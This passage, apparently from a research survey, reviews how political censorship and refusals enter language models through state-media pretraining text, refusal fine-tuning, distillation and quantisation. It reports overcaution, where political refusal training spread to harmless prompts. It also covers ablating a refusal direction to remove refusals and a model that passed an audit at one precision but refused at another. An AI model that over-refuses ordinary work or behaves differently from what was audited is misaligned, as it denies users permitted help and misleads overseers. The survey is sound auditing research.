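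An auditor could also combine the methods by using terms from a crawl, including those that the model didn't refuse, as test prompts for activation matching. This might pick out subjects that the model discusses with a slant. The auditor would still have to read the answers to the highest-scoring prompts and compare them with minimal pairs, since a high score could mean only that the model had learned more about the subject.

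## Where restrictions come from and how they pass between models

An auditor who finds a restriction may want to know whether the developer chose it. A model can inherit a restriction from its pretraining text, its base model, or a teacher model whose answers it learned to imitate, and its developer may never have noticed. Tracing these routes requires different evidence from mapping a boundary: searches of training text, retraining experiments, and comparisons between related models or between checkpoints (copies of one model saved at successive points in training).

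### State media in pretraining text

Governments that control the press also shape the text that models learn from, including models built abroad. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this influence in China's case in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages, for documents that shared long runs of words with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts or with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

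About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

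Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They used scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and general web pages, all in Chinese. A judge model then compared the retrained model's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a copy that had no extra pretraining. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent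 expected if the extra text had no effect.

The other two kinds of text had smaller effects. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democracy, but after training on 64,000 general web pages, it still called China an autocracy.

This is good evidence that state media can cause slant, but the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to counterbalance the new articles, and training on them last probably gave them extra weight.

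Commercial models show a difference in the expected direction. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into a common language. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for questions that weren't about China. When a model did the judging instead, the figures for China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much.

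Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the result with the newest models available at publication. They also found a similar pattern across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in its own language compared with English. This result is a correlation, but the experiment with Llama 2 makes training text a likely cause.

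The studies measure slant and exclude refusals. State newspapers give a model approved narratives to repeat, but they contain few examples of an assistant declining to answer. Pretraining on them therefore explains slanted answers more easily than open refusals.

### One language in two scripts

Comparing a model's responses in Chinese and English changes both the language and the training text behind it, so either could explain a difference. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided most of this problem by comparing Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but the model receives different characters and may associate them with different sources.

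The researchers asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, mostly censored keywords and the names of Chinese political prisoners. They also asked about 491 ordinary nouns as a control. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters described festivals and farming and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in Traditional characters described mass detention and genocide.

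Ahmed and colleagues looked for four signs of bias: different refusal rates, more neutral answers in Simplified characters, weaker associations with opinionated adjectives, and a closer resemblance to censored text. To test for the last, they trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier also distinguished Chinese state media from *New York Times* articles in Chinese with 91 per cent accuracy.

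Every model showed at least one sign of inherited censorship, but the refusals are poor evidence of it because the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850 times), and one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounts for most of the gap. The study counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias.

Without the refusals, all seven models still show some sign of bias when prompted in Chinese. But for Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same sign appeared with the ordinary nouns, so it may be unrelated to censorship. Oddly, the classifier labelled many of the two Claude models' answers in Traditional Chinese as censored, but almost none of their answers in Simplified Chinese.

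That leaves five models with a difference specific to sensitive subjects. The size of the difference is harder to judge because the study relies mainly on significance tests. With more than 11,000 prompts per model in each script, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that Common Crawl, the web archive from which many developers take training text, contains pages from 325 of 326 websites subject to Chinese state controls. Together, the two studies provide strong evidence that censored and state-written text reaches Western models. They also provide reasonable evidence that this text makes some of the models' Chinese answers more cautious or more favourable to the government, but neither shows that it makes the models refuse to answer.

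### Refusals that begin with the same words

Developers teach most refusals during post-training, often by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with written refusals. Many of those refusals begin with similar wording. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that this repetition helps explain why a single direction can control so many refusals.

Each training example pushes the model's activations towards whatever makes the example's first word more likely. At the last layer, the push for a refusal beginning with word *r* is

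*w*ᵣ − Σₖ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the vector the model uses to score word *k* and *p*ₖ is the probability it currently gives that word. If every refusal begins with "I'm", every push contains the same *w*ᵣ, whether the request was about weapons or fraud. The pushes then tend to line up.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. Take a table with one row per example, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, largest first. The stable rank is

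(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

It equals 1 if every row lies along one line, and 10 if the rows extend equally in ten directions. For a table that records only the first word of each refusal, the squared singular values are the word counts, and the formula reduces to

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the commonest first word).

| First words in 100 refusals | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
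|---|---:|---:|
| One word, used 100 times | 1.0 | 1 |
| Ten words, used 10 times each | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ten words, one of them used 70 times | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Variety therefore has little effect if one opening still dominates.

This calculation covers the words in the training data, but the activations may not follow the same pattern. Labunets tested the connection in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from Ai2. On sets of 60 prompts, the differences between the activations on harmful prompts and the harmless average had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, meaning they were concentrated in a few directions. Simulated training steps on refusals changed the activations in a similarly concentrated way. In a middle layer, the main axis of those changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The first word therefore seems to account for part of the direction but not all.

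A fine-tuning experiment provides more direct evidence. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using from 1 to 16 different openings equally often, and compared the copies once each refused about 60 per cent of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

The chemistry questions were harmless, so the result didn't depend on dangerous content. If a developer used the same apology for many unrelated restrictions, those restrictions could all come to share one refusal direction rather than rest on many separate features. Slanted answers have no standard opening, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect a single direction for them.

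The evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters. It covers supervised fine-tuning but not the preference training and reinforcement learning that usually follow. The calculations use only the first token of each response. The copies in the chemistry experiment started from a model that already refused harmful requests, so they may have reused its refusal direction.

### What the base model contributes

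If post-training creates the refusal direction, a base model should not have it. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models already refuse some harmful requests, which suggests at least part of the behaviour comes from pretraining. Evidence from Ai2's models, which have public checkpoints, suggests instead that refusal comes from post-training.

Labunets found that the base version of OLMo-2 1B hardly refused anything and had no direction whose removal made much difference. All four later checkpoints refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts tested. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and stayed much the same afterwards.

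Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in the base model of OLMo-3 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the refusal direction after post-training. The similarity is weak but probably not zero, since 95 per cent of comparable random directions fell below 0.070. Measurement noise doesn't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

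The precursor stabilized across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, but its similarity to the final refusal direction stayed low, between 0.139 and 0.155.

OLMo-3's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, reaching a similarity of 0.999 with its final pretrained form. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and later stages left it there. Reblitz-Richardson compares the refusal figure of 0.155 with 0.999, but 0.757 is the fairer comparison because, like the refusal figure, it spans post-training. The gap is still large, so this model acquired most of its ability to represent right and wrong during pretraining and most of its refusal direction later.

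These findings can be consistent with base models sometimes refusing. A base model may imitate refusals in its training text, which perhaps includes chatbot transcripts, and may do so using activations that post-training largely bypasses. Low cosine similarity also doesn't prove that two directions have different effects, as Joad and colleagues showed in their steering experiments. Adding the base model's direction to the finished model would better test whether that direction can cause refusals.

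Both OLMo models come from the same developer, and pretraining data varies between developers. A base model trained on more chatbot conversations could have a stronger precursor to refusal. An auditor therefore can't assume that a base model is free of refusals, or that its fine-tuned version's refusals began in the base model.

### Training on both sides of the boundary

The boundary's position also depends on what the developer teaches the model to answer. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. Training on about 40,000 refusal examples and no examples of questions to answer raised the model's refusal rate on manipulative requests from 9.5 to 84.8 per cent.

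The restriction spread well beyond politics, the only subject of the training data. The average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3 to 0.1 per cent. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, which merely look risky, rose from 2 to 74 per cent.

To limit this spread, the study built boundary pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. In an invented example, the harmful request might be for a leaflet that frightens pensioners away from voting, and the harmless one for a summary of the parties' pension policies. In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless requests from these pairs to a training set with about 32,000 refusals, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

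| Requests in the new pairs | Refused without harmless partners (%) | Refused with harmless partners (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 32.9 | 4.2 |
| Harmful | 91.9 | 87.7 |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer prompts and correctly refused 64 fewer. That is a net improvement if the two kinds of error are equally bad, but a developer who considers one missed refusal as bad as seven mistaken ones would reject the change.

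The new pairs came from an earlier set of prompts, but the same generator wrote them, so performance on real users' requests could be worse. The study also covers one topic and relies mainly on one model.

In another comparison, the researchers added general examples of helpful answers to the refusals. The trained model refused 15.2 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts when an outside model had written those answers, and 5.2 per cent when Qwen3 had written them itself and a classifier had checked that they weren't refusals. The two sets had nearly the same prompts but differed in both author and checking, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

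These results make one of Liu and colleagues' explanations for broad political refusals in Chinese models more plausible: a developer may intend a narrow restriction but produce a broad one by training mostly on refusals. Official tests may not catch the excess refusals. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* points out that a model can meet China's requirements while refusing harmless prompts related to sensitive subjects.

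### Distilled and retrained models

Restrictions can also pass from one developer's model to another's. Rager and colleagues used their topic crawler on a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek had distilled its much larger R1 model into Llama. Perplexity, an American search company, had then retrained the distilled model to remove its political restrictions and released it as R1 1776.

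| Model | Latest change | Sensitive Chinese political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None (Meta's original) | Answered |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Fine-tuned on R1's outputs | Refused |
| Perplexity R1 1776 70B, 16-bit | Retrained to remove restrictions | Answered |
| Perplexity R1 1776 70B, 8-bit | Weights rounded to save memory | Ten groups of topics refused |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence here of a restriction passing from teacher to student. Llama answered questions on these topics and its distilled version did not, so the refusals must have come from the later training. They also resembled those Cyberey and Evans found in Qwen models distilled from R1. In a sample of 300 responses from the distilled Llama, half of them refusals, 96 per cent of the refusals followed an empty reasoning section.

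The empty reasoning is better evidence of what the model was derived from than of why it refuses. When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. Skipping the reasoning made the first word of a typical refusal more likely, but rarely by enough to change the response.

Exactly what the student copied is less clear. DeepSeek's training examples may have included political questions with R1's refusals, or the student may have generalised from related material. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that the crawler can't distinguish deliberate training from accidental generalisation without access to the data.

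The last two rows concern quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. At 16-bit precision, Perplexity's model explained the Tiananmen protests in detail. The 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and refused. Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version for political censorship and found none, but its public service ran the 8-bit version. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

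Small changes to the weights could explain this result. Suppose retraining moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and quantisation then rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1. The old and new values both become 0.5, so the rounding erases that part of the retraining. If this happened to enough of the relevant weights, the original restriction would return. The comparison doesn't prove that this is the cause, but it shows that a model can pass an audit at one precision and fail at another. An auditor should therefore test the version that people use.

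### What an auditor can infer about origin

An auditor can rule out some explanations for a restriction from behaviour alone. Pan and Xu, for example, rejected general technical weakness as the full cause of Chinese models' refusals. Identifying the source by comparing languages is harder. A restriction that appears only in Chinese may come from Chinese pretraining text or Chinese post-training examples. One that appears in several languages may come from text in just one, since Waight and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on Chinese articles also shifted its answers in other languages, especially Japanese.

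Distinctive habits, such as a stock phrase or an empty reasoning section, can point to a particular teacher. The evidence is stronger when the student's base model lacks those habits. This is true of Llama on Chinese politics but not of Qwen, which has political restrictions of its own. If a Qwen model distilled from R1 gives a slanted answer about Taiwan, the slant could come from either Qwen or R1.

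An auditor can tell whether a restriction is new by comparing a model with its parent, without any training data. Finding the stage that introduced the restriction requires checkpoints from between the two. But successive stages usually differ in their data, training method and number of training steps, so Labunets treats the comparison of OLMo-2 checkpoints as descriptive. It shows when the refusal direction appeared but doesn't isolate the cause.

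To find the cause of a restriction, an auditor would need the training data and a way to retrain the model without the suspected examples. Searching the data for refusals on the restricted topic is easier, and finding many would be strong evidence that they caused the restriction. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the data isn't the cause, because the Qwen model in *Safety for Whom?* learned to refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts from examples that were all about politics.
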